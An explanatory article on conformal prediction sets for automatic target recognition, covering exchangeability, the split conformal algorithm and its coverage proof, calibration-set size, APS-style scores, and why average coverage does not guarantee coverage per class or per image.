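# Conformal prediction sets for target recognition and their exchangeability assumption

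## Target recognition and the idea of a prediction set

Automatic target recognition (ATR) uses software to find and name objects of interest in sensor data, most often military vehicles, ships or aircraft. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) describes ATR as a part of computer vision that is widely used in military and surveillance work. The sensor may be a video camera, an infrared camera that records heat, or a radar. Much of the research concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud. SAR combines the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path into a picture of the ground.

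Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a classifier's outputs into lists of labels that contain the right label at a stated rate. In target recognition, it would let a system report that an image may show a tank or a truck, instead of reporting only a tank. The rate holds provided that the new image and the labelled images the method uses are interchangeable in a precise statistical sense.

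### What a recogniser reports

The recogniser is the learned model that assigns a target class to a sensor image, radar return or track. It scores each class on a fixed list. Suppose it scores one image 0.48 for tank, 0.37 for truck, 0.10 for bus and 0.05 for other, and these four classes are the whole list. A conventional system reports the class with the highest score, so the operator reads "tank".

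The four scores look like probabilities because they are positive and add up to one. A neural network's last step rescales its raw outputs to have these properties, even when the image shows none of the four classes. For 0.48 to be a reliable probability, about 48 of every 100 images with that tank score would have to show tanks. Statisticians call scores with this property calibrated, and ordinary training does not guarantee it. Training adjusts the network to raise the score of the right label on the training images. It can keep making the scores more extreme even after the network classifies nearly all of those images correctly, and the network then tends to be overconfident on new images.

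A system can separate targets from non-targets well without giving accurate probabilities. Suppose it gives each image a single score between zero and one for "target". Squaring every score would leave the images in the same order, so the system would separate the two groups exactly as well, but a 0.9 would become 0.81. The 2005 study *Receiver operating characteristic and confidence error metrics* examined two performance metrics for target recognition. One was the area under the receiver operating characteristic, which depends only on how well the scores separate the two groups, and the other was a "confidence error". In *Confidence Calibration Metrics*, a 2023 literature review, Hagopian, Plackowski and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States noted that nobody had yet produced a proper summary of the ways to measure calibration.

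### From one label to a set

In the running example, the recogniser gave tank less than half of the total score, with truck not far behind. A prediction set is the list of labels that the method cannot rule out for one input, and here it might be {tank, truck}. Unlike the single answer "tank", this set shows the operator which two kinds of vehicle the system failed to separate.

To decide which labels go into the prediction set, the method uses a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used in training. It also uses a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a label fits an input according to the recogniser, such as one minus the class score. For the example image, this gives 0.52 for tank, 0.63 for truck, 0.90 for bus and 0.95 for other. The method computes a threshold from the nonconformity scores in the calibration set and leaves out every label whose score is above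 it. Any threshold from 0.63 up to just under 0.90 produces {tank, truck}.

The user chooses the miss rate, α, which is the share of cases in which the set may omit the true label. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains it, and the target coverage is 1 − α. With a miss rate of 0.10, an operator who works through 200 images should expect about 180 sets that include the true label and about 20 that do not. This 90 per cent comes from the calibration cases, not from adding up the recogniser's scores. The scores for {tank, truck}, 0.48 and 0.37, add up to 85 per cent, but that would be the chance that the set contains the true label only if the scores were accurate probabilities, which conformal prediction does not assume.

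The coverage percentage is also an average over all the inputs and calibration sets that might have been drawn, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, stress that the percentage is a property of the procedure and need not be the probability that a particular set, once produced, contains the correct label.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the coverage holds even when the model fits the data extremely badly. The sets become larger, however, and a recogniser that cannot tell its classes apart will produce sets that list nearly every label. A set of all four labels is certain to be correct but gives the operator no information, so coverage alone is never enough to judge a system.

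### Exchangeability

The rate relies on the assumption that the cases are exchangeable. This means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, so every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely.

Suppose a dealer shuffles a pack of cards numbered from 1 to 100, then deals ten cards face up and an eleventh face down. Each of the eleven cards is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the hidden card is the highest is one in eleven. If the dealer skips the shuffle and the pack is in ascending order, the hidden card is always the highest. The face-up cards correspond to the calibration scores, and the hidden card corresponds to the nonconformity score of the new image under its true label. The coverage theorem follows from the same reasoning about ranks.

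Shafer and Vovk use game tiles for the same purpose. One player writes each observed value on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and hands the bag to a second player, who can see the values but not their original order. If the bag holds 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7, there are 30 distinct orders, all equally likely under exchangeability. The chance that the last value was a 4 is therefore two in five, whatever process produced the numbers. The method is appealing for target recognition because it needs no model of how tanks and trucks look on radar.

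For images, the clearest case is a test range, where engineers park known vehicles and record them, so the label of every image is known for certain. Suppose a technician shuffles 2,000 images from one campaign, uses 1,000 as the calibration set and treats the rest as new. Shuffling makes the images exchangeable, even though many show the same truck from neighbouring angles. If the technician instead calibrated on Monday's images and tested on Friday's, taken after rain, the order would carry information and the argument for exchangeability would fail.

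Textbooks more often assume that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case comes from the same source and knowing one case gives no information about another. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption. Cards from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because a card already drawn cannot turn up again. The same is true of images drawn without replacement from a finite archive.

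Shafer and Vovk give a second kind of example with two tosses of a coin. Exchangeability requires only that heads-then-tails has the same probability as tails-then-heads. Let somebody pick, at random and out of sight, either a coin that lands heads nine times in ten or one that lands tails nine times in ten, and toss it twice. The probabilities are then:

| | Second toss heads | Second toss tails |
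|---|---|---|
| First toss heads | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| First toss tails | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Heads then tails is as likely as tails then heads, so the tosses are exchangeable, but they are far from independent. The chance of heads on the second toss is 0.5 before any toss and rises to 0.41/0.50, or 0.82, after a head on the first, because the first head is evidence about which coin is being tossed.

The same reasoning applies if the two coins are replaced by two test ranges, one dry and one under snow. If one range is picked at random and all the images, both calibration and new, come from it, they are exchangeable, even though the first snowy image gives away what the next will look like. If the calibration images come from the dry range and the new ones from the snowy range, they are not exchangeable. Exchangeable cases must all have the same distribution, just as i.i.d. cases must, but they need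 not be independent. For sequences that could go on forever, dropping independence weakens the assumption fairly little. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which Shafer and Vovk cite, every such exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. ones, like the flips of a coin that somebody picks once and then keeps. The user need not know which range the images come from, but the range must stay the same between calibration and use. That requirement is the main difficulty for a recogniser that goes to places where nobody has collected labelled images.

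### Where the method came from

The idea of a prediction set began with handwritten digits. In his 1996 inaugural lecture at Royal Holloway, University of London, reissued with new remarks in *Machine learning* (Gammerman, 2025), Gammerman complained that classification was black and white. One digit may be a clear 2, another a clear 7, and a third somewhere between them, yet the classifier assigns all three firmly to one class or the other. He wanted the output to show degrees of confidence.

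Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published the first conformal method in 1998, in *Learning by Transduction*. They built it on the support vector machine, a classifier that draws the boundary between two classes using a small number of critical training cases, called support vectors. For each new digit they trained the machine twice, once with the digit labelled 2 and once with it labelled 7. A wrongly labelled digit tends to become a support vector. Under exchangeability, however, a correctly labelled digit is no more likely than any other case to be one, so if a tenth of the cases are support vectors, it has a one-in-ten chance of being among them. If a digit becomes a support vector when labelled 7, this is therefore evidence that it is a 2, with a confidence of one minus the fraction of support vectors.

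Gammerman and colleagues tried this on US postal digits, with 800 for training and 100 for testing. Choosing the label with the higher confidence produced five errors and one undecided case, compared with one error for the ordinary support vector machine. So they kept the ordinary machine's label and attached the new confidence to it. All the confidences fell between 0.883 and 0.915, so they hardly distinguished easy digits from hard ones. A companion measure, which is low when the new digit looks odd under both labels, did better. It flagged six digits, including the one that was misclassified. At this stage the method produced one label with a confidence, not yet a set. Gammerman and colleagues had stated their results for i.i.d. data, but they observed near the end of the paper that they had actually used only exchangeability.

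The method was slow because it restarted the computation for every new case. With four target classes, applying it directly would mean training the recogniser four times for each image. In 2002, Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues removed the retraining in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* by splitting the labelled data in two. They fitted the model once, on a "proper training set", and measured its errors on a separate calibration set. Each new case then requires only one run of the model and a comparison with the calibration errors. Surkov, Gammerman and Vovk (2002) applied the split approach to classification in *Inductive Confidence Machine for pattern recognition*. The split version is the practical choice for a large neural network.

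Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the procedure on house prices in Boston, where the prediction is a range of prices instead of a set of labels. They divided the data at random 100 times, with 382 cases for training, 99 for calibration and 25 for testing. With one type of model, the ranges contained the true price in 93.6, 97.4 and 99.3 per cent of cases when the researchers asked for 90, 95 and 99 per cent. Because the random division made the cases exchangeable, the result confirms that the procedure works as the mathematics predicts, but it does not show how well the procedure would work on houses in another city. Their proof requires only the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, so in target recognition the training images may come from anywhere, including a simulator.

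The method spread slowly outside this circle. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), Angelopoulos and Bates credit Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues with popularizing it in the United States.

Radar engineers had meanwhile recognised the same need. In *An informative confidence metric for ATR*, Richards, Bow and Bray (2003), at Sandia, argued that most researchers had concentrated on declaring a target, meaning detecting and identifying it in a SAR image, and had overlooked how far an image analyst could rely on that declaration. They held that each declaration needs its own confidence measure. They proposed one that also weighs the competing target hypotheses, and showed that recognisers that seem alike can differ fundamentally in whether they can identify anything with high confidence. Twenty years later,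 in *Confidence Assessment for Automatic Target Recognition*, Richards still found the subject "understudied" and often neglected. His method differs mathematically from conformal prediction, but it similarly has engineers characterise the recogniser in advance, which leaves a simple computation for when it runs.

Richards blamed the neglect partly on confusion about what confidence should represent. In conformal prediction, it is the share of exchangeable cases in which the set contains the true label. An analyst looking at a single radar image needs to know what that guarantee means for the next target and under which conditions it holds.

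## How the sets are built and why the coverage theorem holds

The coverage percentage comes from counting positions in a sorted list of scores, and split conformal prediction is simple enough to run by hand on a small example.

### The algorithm

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the recogniser on one part of the labelled data and choose a nonconformity score. Neither changes after this step.
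2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases under its true label.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The symbol ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new image, compute the score of every label and keep each label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

Suppose an engineer has 19 calibration images and uses one minus the class score as the nonconformity score. A truck to which the recogniser gave 0.83 for "truck" contributes a score of 0.17. A bus to which it gave only 0.14 for "bus" contributes 0.86. Sorted, the 19 scores are:

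0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.21, 0.24, 0.29, 0.33, 0.38, 0.44, 0.51, 0.58, 0.66, 0.71, 0.86

With a miss rate of 0.10, k is 20 × 0.90 = 18, and the eighteenth score is 0.71. The image in the running example scored 0.52 for tank, 0.63 for truck, 0.90 for bus and 0.95 for other, so its prediction set is {tank, truck}. Other miss rates give other sets from the same 19 scores:

| Miss rate α | k | Threshold | Prediction set |
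|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 | 0.51 | empty |
| 0.20 | 16 | 0.58 | {tank} |
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.71 | {tank, truck} |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.86 | {tank, truck} |
| 0.01 | 20 | none | {tank, truck, bus, other} |

At a miss rate of 0.25, even tank's score is just above the threshold, so the set is empty. An empty set always counts as a miss, and the 25 per cent allowance includes these misses. To avoid showing operators an empty list, an engineer can add the label with the highest class score, since adding a label never lowers coverage. At a miss rate of 0.01, k is 20 but there are only 19 scores, so the set includes every label.

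### Why the coverage holds

Let S be the score of a new image under its true label. The set contains the true label exactly when S is no larger than the threshold, so the proof does not use the scores of the wrong labels. Assume for the moment that no two scores are equal.

1. The set contains the true label exactly when S is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score.
2. Add S to the n calibration scores and sort all n + 1 of them. S is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it occupies one of the first k positions in this longer list.
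3. Because the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, S is equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 positions, so the chance that it occupies one of the first k is k/(n + 1). **This is the only line that uses exchangeability.**
4. Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), the chance k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α.

With 19 calibration images and a miss rate of 0.10, the new score has 20 possible positions, and 18 of them lead to a correct set, which gives 90 per cent coverage. Apart from line 3, the proof is arithmetic that holds for any list of numbers. Suppose fresh snow raises the scores of new images, so that they land in the top two positions 8 times in 20 instead of 2. The threshold stays at 0.71, so coverage falls to 60 per cent.

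Line 3 requires exchangeable scores, whereas the assumption is that the cases are exchangeable. Exchangeable cases give exchangeable scores here because the engineer fixed the recogniser before looking at the calibration images. The same formula then turns every case into its score, so reordering the cases only reorders the scores. This would fail if the calibration images had also been used for training. A recogniser usually fits its training images better than new ones, so their scores would be too low, and so would the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a subtler example in their textbook, in which somebody compares two models on the calibration set and keeps the one with the lower error. The guarantee no longer holds, because that model may have had the lower error by luck on those cases. A team that wants to compare recognisers therefore needs another batch of labelled images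 for the comparison.

The n + 1 in the formula for k accounts for the new score. With 10 calibration images and a 90 per cent target, the formula selects the tenth-smallest score as the threshold, which gives coverage of 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The smallest threshold that covers 90 per cent of the calibration images would be the ninth-smallest score, which gives coverage of only 9/11, or about 82 per cent. In the example with 19 images, the threshold of 0.71 must cover 18 of the 19 calibration images, almost 95 per cent, to cover 90 per cent of new ones. The correction shrinks as the calibration set grows.

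The same argument limits how far coverage can exceed the target. Rounding up adds less than one to k, so if no scores are tied, the coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration cases and a miss rate of 0.10, k is 901 and the coverage is 901/1,001, or about 90.01 per cent.

Tied scores can only raise the chance that the new score falls at or below the threshold, so the lower bound on coverage still holds, but the upper bound is no longer guaranteed. Suppose a recogniser rounds its outputs and reports exactly 1.00 for the right class on 95 per cent of images, giving them all a nonconformity score of zero. With a large calibration set and a 90 per cent target, the threshold is almost certain to be zero, and the sets cover about 95 per cent of cases. Breaking ties at random removes the excess coverage.

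### How many calibration cases are enough

The threshold exists only if k is no larger than n, which requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases. The minimum is 9 cases for a miss rate of 0.10, 19 for 0.05, 99 for 0.01 and 999 for 0.001. With fewer than 99 cases at a miss rate of 0.01, every set must contain every label, however good the recogniser is.

With 19 calibration images, the new image's score is higher than all the calibration scores one time in 20. Even a threshold at the highest calibration score would therefore miss 5 per cent of the time. The data don't show how much higher the new score might be, so a set can guarantee a lower miss rate only by including every possible label.

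With 99 calibration images, the minimum for a miss rate of 0.01, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so a single labelling error can determine it. If someone has recorded a truck as a bus and the recogniser gives "bus" a class score of 0.001, the threshold becomes 0.999, and the prediction sets for later images include nearly every label. Using a separate threshold for each vehicle type, which is one way to seek coverage for a given class, would require at least 99 images of each type.

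A larger calibration set also makes the coverage more predictable. An engineer may use the threshold from one calibration set for months, and that threshold's long-run coverage could be above or below the 90 per cent average.

For independent cases from one source, with continuous scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of this coverage. Replace each score by the share of all possible cases that would score no higher. These shares follow a uniform distribution between zero and one, whatever the recogniser and whatever the targets. The coverage of the threshold is the share that belongs to the k-th smallest calibration score, so it behaves like the k-th smallest of n random numbers between zero and one. That quantity has a distribution called Beta(k, n + 1 − k). Its mean is k/(n + 1) and its variance is k(n + 1 − k)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)). For a miss rate of 0.10, this gives:

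| Calibration cases | k | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 77% to 98% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 85% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% |

The spread in coverage across calibration sets shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many labelled images. A hundred cases are enough for a stable average, but they don't give much confidence in any one threshold, because about 45 per cent of calibration sets of that size give coverage below 90 per cent.

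An engineer who wants protection against an unlucky calibration set can pick a higher score as the threshold. With 100 cases, taking the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st reduces the chance that long-run coverage falls below 90 per cent to about 2 per cent, but it also makes the lists longer.

Measuring coverage on test images adds a second source of scatter. If true coverage is 90 per cent, the coverage measured on 200 independent test images has a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points from sampling alone. A measured coverage of 87 per cent would then be weak evidence of a problem, even with 1,000 calibration cases.

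The Beta result needs independence, but the coverage theorem does not. Suppose a technician shuffles a closed archive of 101 images and calibrates on 100 of them. The images are exchangeable, and the average coverage over all shuffles is at least 90 per cent. Once the 100 are known, however, only one image remains. Its set either contains the true label or omits it, so the coverage given the calibration set is one or zero, and the Beta distribution does not apply. For a similar reason, a thousand frames of the same ten vehicles are not a thousand independent cases, and the last row of the table would probably make their threshold look more reliable than it is.

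### Three scores and the sets they produce

The theorem holds for any nonconformity score fixed in advance. The score determines which labels are in the sets and how large the sets are, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call choosing it the most important decision in applying the method.

Scoring each label by one minus its class score applies the same cutoff to every image. A threshold of 0.71 keeps each label with a class score of at least 0.29. On a blurred image, the recogniser might give 0.30 for tank, 0.27 for truck, 0.23 for bus and 0.20 for other. Only tank reaches the cutoff, so the set has one label, just as it would for a sharp image with 0.90 for tank, even though the recogniser can hardly separate the classes on the blurred image. If tank had scored 0.28, the set would have been empty.

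Romano, Sesia and Candès proposed adaptive prediction sets (APS) in 2020 so that harder images would get longer lists. A label's APS score is the sum of the class scores of all the labels ranked above it. On the blurred image, tank scores 0 because nothing ranks above it, truck scores 0.30, bus scores 0.30 + 0.27 = 0.57, and other scores 0.80. The method therefore adds labels in ranked order until those on the list account for enough of the total class score. The original version also adds a random fraction of the label's own class score, which breaks ties.

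Each score needs its own threshold. Suppose the recogniser ranked the true label first on 15 of the 19 calibration images. Without the random fraction, the APS score of each of those images is 0. On the other four, the class scores of the labels ranked above the true one added up to 0.50, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.83. The APS threshold is then the eighteenth smallest score, 0.62, and the blurred image gets the set {tank, truck, bus}.

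Regularised APS, which Angelopoulos, Bates, Malik and Jordan published in 2021, adds a penalty to labels far down the ranking. It addresses a difficulty with long class lists, where a recogniser may spread a little of its total score over hundreds of unlikely labels and APS may have to collect many of them to reach its threshold. Suppose the penalty is 0.10 for each place below first. If the true label came second on the calibration images with APS scores of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.62, and third on the one with 0.83, their new scores are 0.60, 0.68, 0.72 and 1.03. The threshold becomes 0.72. For the blurred image, the three methods compare as follows:

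| | Class score | One minus class score | APS | Regularised APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Bus | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Other | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Threshold | | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Prediction set | | {tank} | {tank, truck, bus} | {tank, truck} |

All three scores produce {tank, truck} on the original running example and {tank} on the sharp image. They differ mainly on hard images. The engineer must also choose the size of the penalty, without using the calibration images. With only four target classes, there is no long tail of labels to trim, so regularisation helps less than it does with a thousand.

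The two simpler scores suit different goals. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the class scores approach the true probabilities as the data grow, one minus the class score leads to the smallest average set size with the required coverage. Under similar conditions, the APS score leads to the smallest sets that come close to a fixed coverage for each kind of image. The first score gives smaller sets on average because it allows more misses on hard images and fewer on easy ones.

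In APS without random tie-breaking, the threshold is 0 if the recogniser ranks the true label first on at least 18 of the 19 calibration images. Each set then contains only the top-ranked label, so the coverage equals the recogniser's accuracy.

A poor recogniser gives low class scores to many true labels, which makes its calibration scores high and raises the threshold. If the eighteenth score in the running example were 0.92 instead of 0.71, the set would include bus, whose score is 0.90. The sets still contain the true label 90 per cent of the time, but they also contain more wrong labels.

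In the extreme case, a recogniser assigns random scores to the four classes without regard to the image. A threshold that admits the true label nine times in ten then admits each wrong label just as often, so the average list has 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 labels. Listing all four labels nine times in ten and none otherwise would give the same coverage and average length without a recogniser.

Real classifiers show the same relation between accuracy and list length. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, applied regularised APS to three existing classifiers. They set each target to the coverage that fixed lists of the top three labels had reached on the calibration data:

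| Task | Classes | Accuracy of top label | Target coverage | Measured coverage | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 20 | 83.3% | 93.5% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions in online comments | 10 | 67.2% | 91.5% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Types of named entity in text | 10 | 91.1% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

The emotion classifier was the least accurate and had the longest lists on average, even though it had the lowest coverage target and half as many classes as the object classifier. The entity classifier was more accurate than the object classifier but needed slightly longer lists, though its target allowed only about a third as many misses. Because the targets differ, the average list lengths don't directly rank the three classifiers. All three measured coverages were close to their targets, as the theorem predicts for data drawn from the same source as the calibration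 cases.

### Prediction sets as hypothesis tests

Keeping every label whose p-value is greater than α produces exactly the same sets as the threshold. A label's p-value is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the label's score, plus one, divided by n + 1. In the running example, four calibration scores are at least 0.52, so tank has a p-value of 5/20, or 0.25. Truck has 4/20, or 0.20, while bus and other have 1/20, or 0.05. Each label drops out of the set when the miss rate α reaches its p-value. The p-values are not probabilities of the labels, so 0.25 is not the chance that the vehicle is a tank.

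In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) treat this p-value as a test of whether all n + 1 cases are exchangeable once the trial label is filled in. Statisticians often describe it instead as a test of the claim that the new case has a particular label. The procedure labels the new image "bus", tests whether the completed list looks like a random shuffle, and drops "bus" from the set if the test rejects. If the cases are exchangeable, the test rejects the true label with probability at most α, so the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, as the coverage theorem states.

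Under this formulation, a change of radar or season makes the list non-exchangeable even with the true label filled in. The exchangeability hypothesis is then false for every label, and α no longer limits how often the test rejects the true label. The test also cannot distinguish a wrong label from a changed sensor, since either can produce an unusually high score.

Tibshirani and colleagues use this view to give a short proof that any method whose sets reach the target coverage for every exchangeable source must be a conformal method with some score. Any 20 labelled images put in random order form an exchangeable source, so a method with a miss rate of 0.10 may omit the true label of the last image in at most a tenth of the possible orders. A rule that obeys this limit for every collection of 20 images is a permutation test, which compares the observed order with all the others, and such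 tests produce conformal sets. Vovk and his colleagues had already established the result, and the 2026 paper derives it from testing theory that dates largely from the mid-twentieth century.

The proof does not extend to methods that need to work only for i.i.d. data. Tibshirani and colleagues illustrate this with two tosses of one coin. Whatever the coin's bias, the chance of one head and one tail is at most a half. A method could therefore miss too often when the tosses differ, miss less often when they match, and still stay within its allowed miss rate for every coin. But exchangeability also allows a source that always yields one head and one tail in random order, and there the method would miss too often. The theorem therefore does not rule out methods outside the conformal family that rely on independence, although the paper does not construct one for prediction.

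When the score depends on the other cases in the list, textbooks usually require that their order not affect it. Tibshirani and colleagues show that coverage holds without this condition, provided that the test compares all the orders of the data. The condition is there to save computation, since 20 images have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, but a score that doesn't depend on order needs only 20 comparisons.

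The paper's last main result is that, among all methods with valid coverage for exchangeable data, the smallest average set comes from a conformal method that breaks ties randomly and scores each label as one divided by its true probability given the image. This holds for any number of calibration cases, whereas most earlier results described the limit of unlimited data. Koning and van Meer reached essentially the same conclusion in 2025 by another route, and the 2026 paper presents it as a demonstration of its approach, not as a new discovery.

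Conformal sets depend only on the order of the scores, and for a label with probability p, 1/p and 1 − p give the same order. The plain score would therefore minimise average set length if the recogniser's class scores were the true probabilities. Nobody knows the true probabilities for a vehicle under trees or camouflage, so a recogniser can only approximate this optimum. Shorter lists on average at the same coverage require better estimates of those probabilities or stronger assumptions about the data than exchangeability.

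## What average coverage does not promise an operator

The coverage theorem applies to the average over many cases, but an operator has to judge one image at a time. Even if the images are exchangeable and the prediction sets reach 95 per cent coverage overall, coverage can be much lower for one class of vehicle or for the image the operator is viewing.

### Coverage on average, for a class and for one image

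Take an invented recogniser with four classes: tank, military truck, bus and ambulance. Its users treat tanks and military trucks as lawful targets, and buses and ambulances as protected. With a miss rate of 0.05, it processes 1,000 new images:

| True class | Images | Sets that contain the true label | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 500 | 480 | 96.0% |
| Military truck | 300 | 287 | 95.7% |
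| Bus | 180 | 171 | 95.0% |
| Ambulance | 20 | 12 | 60.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

Overall coverage meets the target, yet the sets leave out "ambulance" for 8 of the 20 ambulances. Eight misses hardly affect an average over 1,000 images. Ambulances also have little influence on the threshold, because they make up only about 2 per cent of the calibration images. The sets could omit the true label for all 20 ambulances and still reach 95 per cent coverage, as long as they omitted it for no more than 30 of the other 980 vehicles.

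If the overall miss rate is α, coverage for a class that makes up a share s of all cases can be as low as 1 − α/s. When α is 0.05, coverage is guaranteed to be at least 75 per cent for a class with a fifth of the cases and at least 50 per cent for a class with a tenth. A class with a twentieth of the cases or less has no guarantee.

Class-wise coverage is the share of cases of one true class in which the set contains the true label. It is still an average, so coverage of 95 per cent for ambulances could combine 99 per cent for the nine in ten that stand in the open with 59 per cent for those under trees. Input-wise coverage is the chance that the set contains the true label for one particular image. Operators would like this kind because they can see the image but do not know the true class.

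*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for their likely fall in blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95 per cent of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right for more than 95 per cent of older patients.

Average coverage does limit how many images can have poor coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that for any share δ, at least 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With an overall miss rate α of 0.05, at least half of all images have coverage of 90 per cent or more, and at least nine in ten have coverage of 50 per cent or more. If more than a tenth of images had a miss chance above 50 per cent, they alone would push the overall miss rate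 above 5 per cent. The bound does not identify the images with poor coverage.

A tighter version of the bound uses the variance of coverage from image to image. A variance of 0.007, for example, would mean that at least nine in ten images had coverage of about 70 per cent or more. Colombo estimated the variance at 0.007 to 0.008 for four conformal methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. These estimates give little information about how uneven the coverage was, because Colombo estimated the coverage at each image from only about eight neighbouring images. With so few, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.006 even if coverage were the same everywhere, and averaging over neighbours can hide a small group of images with bad coverage.

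### Why no method can promise coverage for every image

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that no method can guarantee input-wise coverage for every possible source of data and still produce informative sets. He adapted an argument by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, who published their version in a journal in 2014. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof in their textbook. Applied to the four-class recogniser, it runs as follows:

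1. Suppose a method guarantees 95 per cent coverage for every individual image, whatever the source of the data, and uses 1,000 calibration images.
2. Take the image now on the screen. It has so many pixels that the source will practically never produce exactly the same image again, so the calibration set contains no copy of it.
3. Imagine an altered source that behaves like the real one, except that once in a billion draws it delivers exactly this image with the label "bus". Under the altered source, whenever this image appears, it almost certainly shows a bus.
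4. The guarantee applies to the altered source too. With calibration images from that source, the method must include "bus" in its set for this image at least 95 per cent of the time.
5. The chance that 1,000 calibration images from the altered source include the special case is at most one in a million. Without it, they look just like calibration images from the real source. The method must therefore include "bus" at least 95 per cent of the time under the real source as well, give or take one in a million. Making the special case rarer still removes even that small allowance.
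6. Nothing in these steps depends on the label being "bus", so the same holds for tank, military truck and ambulance.

Each of the four labels is therefore in the set at least 95 per cent of the time, so the average set has at least 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 labels, as many as a system with no recogniser would need.

The result applies to easy data as well as hard data. Because 1,000 calibration images can never rule out the altered source, a method that guarantees coverage for every source cannot reserve long lists for vehicles that are hard to separate. It must give useless sets even for the easy ones. The theorem strictly requires that no single input have a positive probability, which digital images cannot satisfy because there are finitely many of them. But the same argument works almost unchanged as long as each exact image is far rarer than one in 1,000.

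The theorem rules out a guarantee of coverage for each image, but it does not show that coverage is poor for any particular image. If similar images have similar label probabilities, nearby calibration images provide information about a new one. Statisticians have used such assumptions to build methods that approach coverage for each input as the data grow, but the guarantees then depend on those assumptions, which conformal prediction avoids.

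Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee than 95 per cent coverage for every individual. It requires 95 per cent coverage for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the cases. One crude way to achieve this is to lower the overall miss rate from α, here 0.05, to αδ. Even if all the misses fell on one such group, its miss rate could not exceed α. Protecting every group as rare as the ambulances, which make up 2 per cent of the cases, would require an overall miss rate of 0.001. This takes at least 999 calibration images and usually produces much longer lists. For predictions that are ranges of numbers, Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions. The difficulty is that the guarantee must hold for every possible group, including arbitrary collections of images that nobody would think of protecting. Engineers can do better if they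 name the groups in advance.

### Thresholds for each class

Mondrian conformal prediction divides the cases into non-overlapping groups and computes a separate threshold for each group. When the groups are the true classes, the method compares the image's bus score only with the scores of calibration buses to determine whether to list "bus".

In the running example, the single threshold of 0.71 excluded bus, which had a score of 0.90, from the set {tank, truck}. Suppose the recogniser often gives real buses a low class score, so that the threshold from calibration buses is 0.92. If the other class thresholds don't change the decisions on the other classes, the set becomes {tank, truck, bus}.

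The proof is the earlier ranking argument restricted to one class. If the new image shows a bus, its score is equally likely to take any position among the scores of the calibration buses. Because each threshold uses only one class, the guarantee still holds if the mix of classes changes, provided the images within each class remain exchangeable. Engineers can therefore collect extra ambulance images without matching the true proportion of ambulances.

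Vovk tested the idea on a standard collection of 4,601 messages, each labelled as genuine email or spam. He used 999 messages for calibration and 1,000 for testing, set the miss rate at 5 per cent, and averaged the results over eight random divisions of the data:

| True class | Misses with one threshold | Misses with a threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine email | 3.64% | 5.10% |
| Spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |
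| All messages | 5.75% | 5.11% |

With a single threshold for both classes, the sets missed spam about two and a half times as often as genuine email. Using a separate threshold for each class removed almost all of the difference and raised the share of sets with both labels only from 0.41 to 1.15 per cent. This was an easy case, with two classes and nearly 400 spam messages for calibration. Vovk also found that, with a single threshold, the sets missed 6.70 per cent of messages with few dollar signs and 2.86 per cent of those with many. A threshold for each class does not guarantee even coverage across such features.

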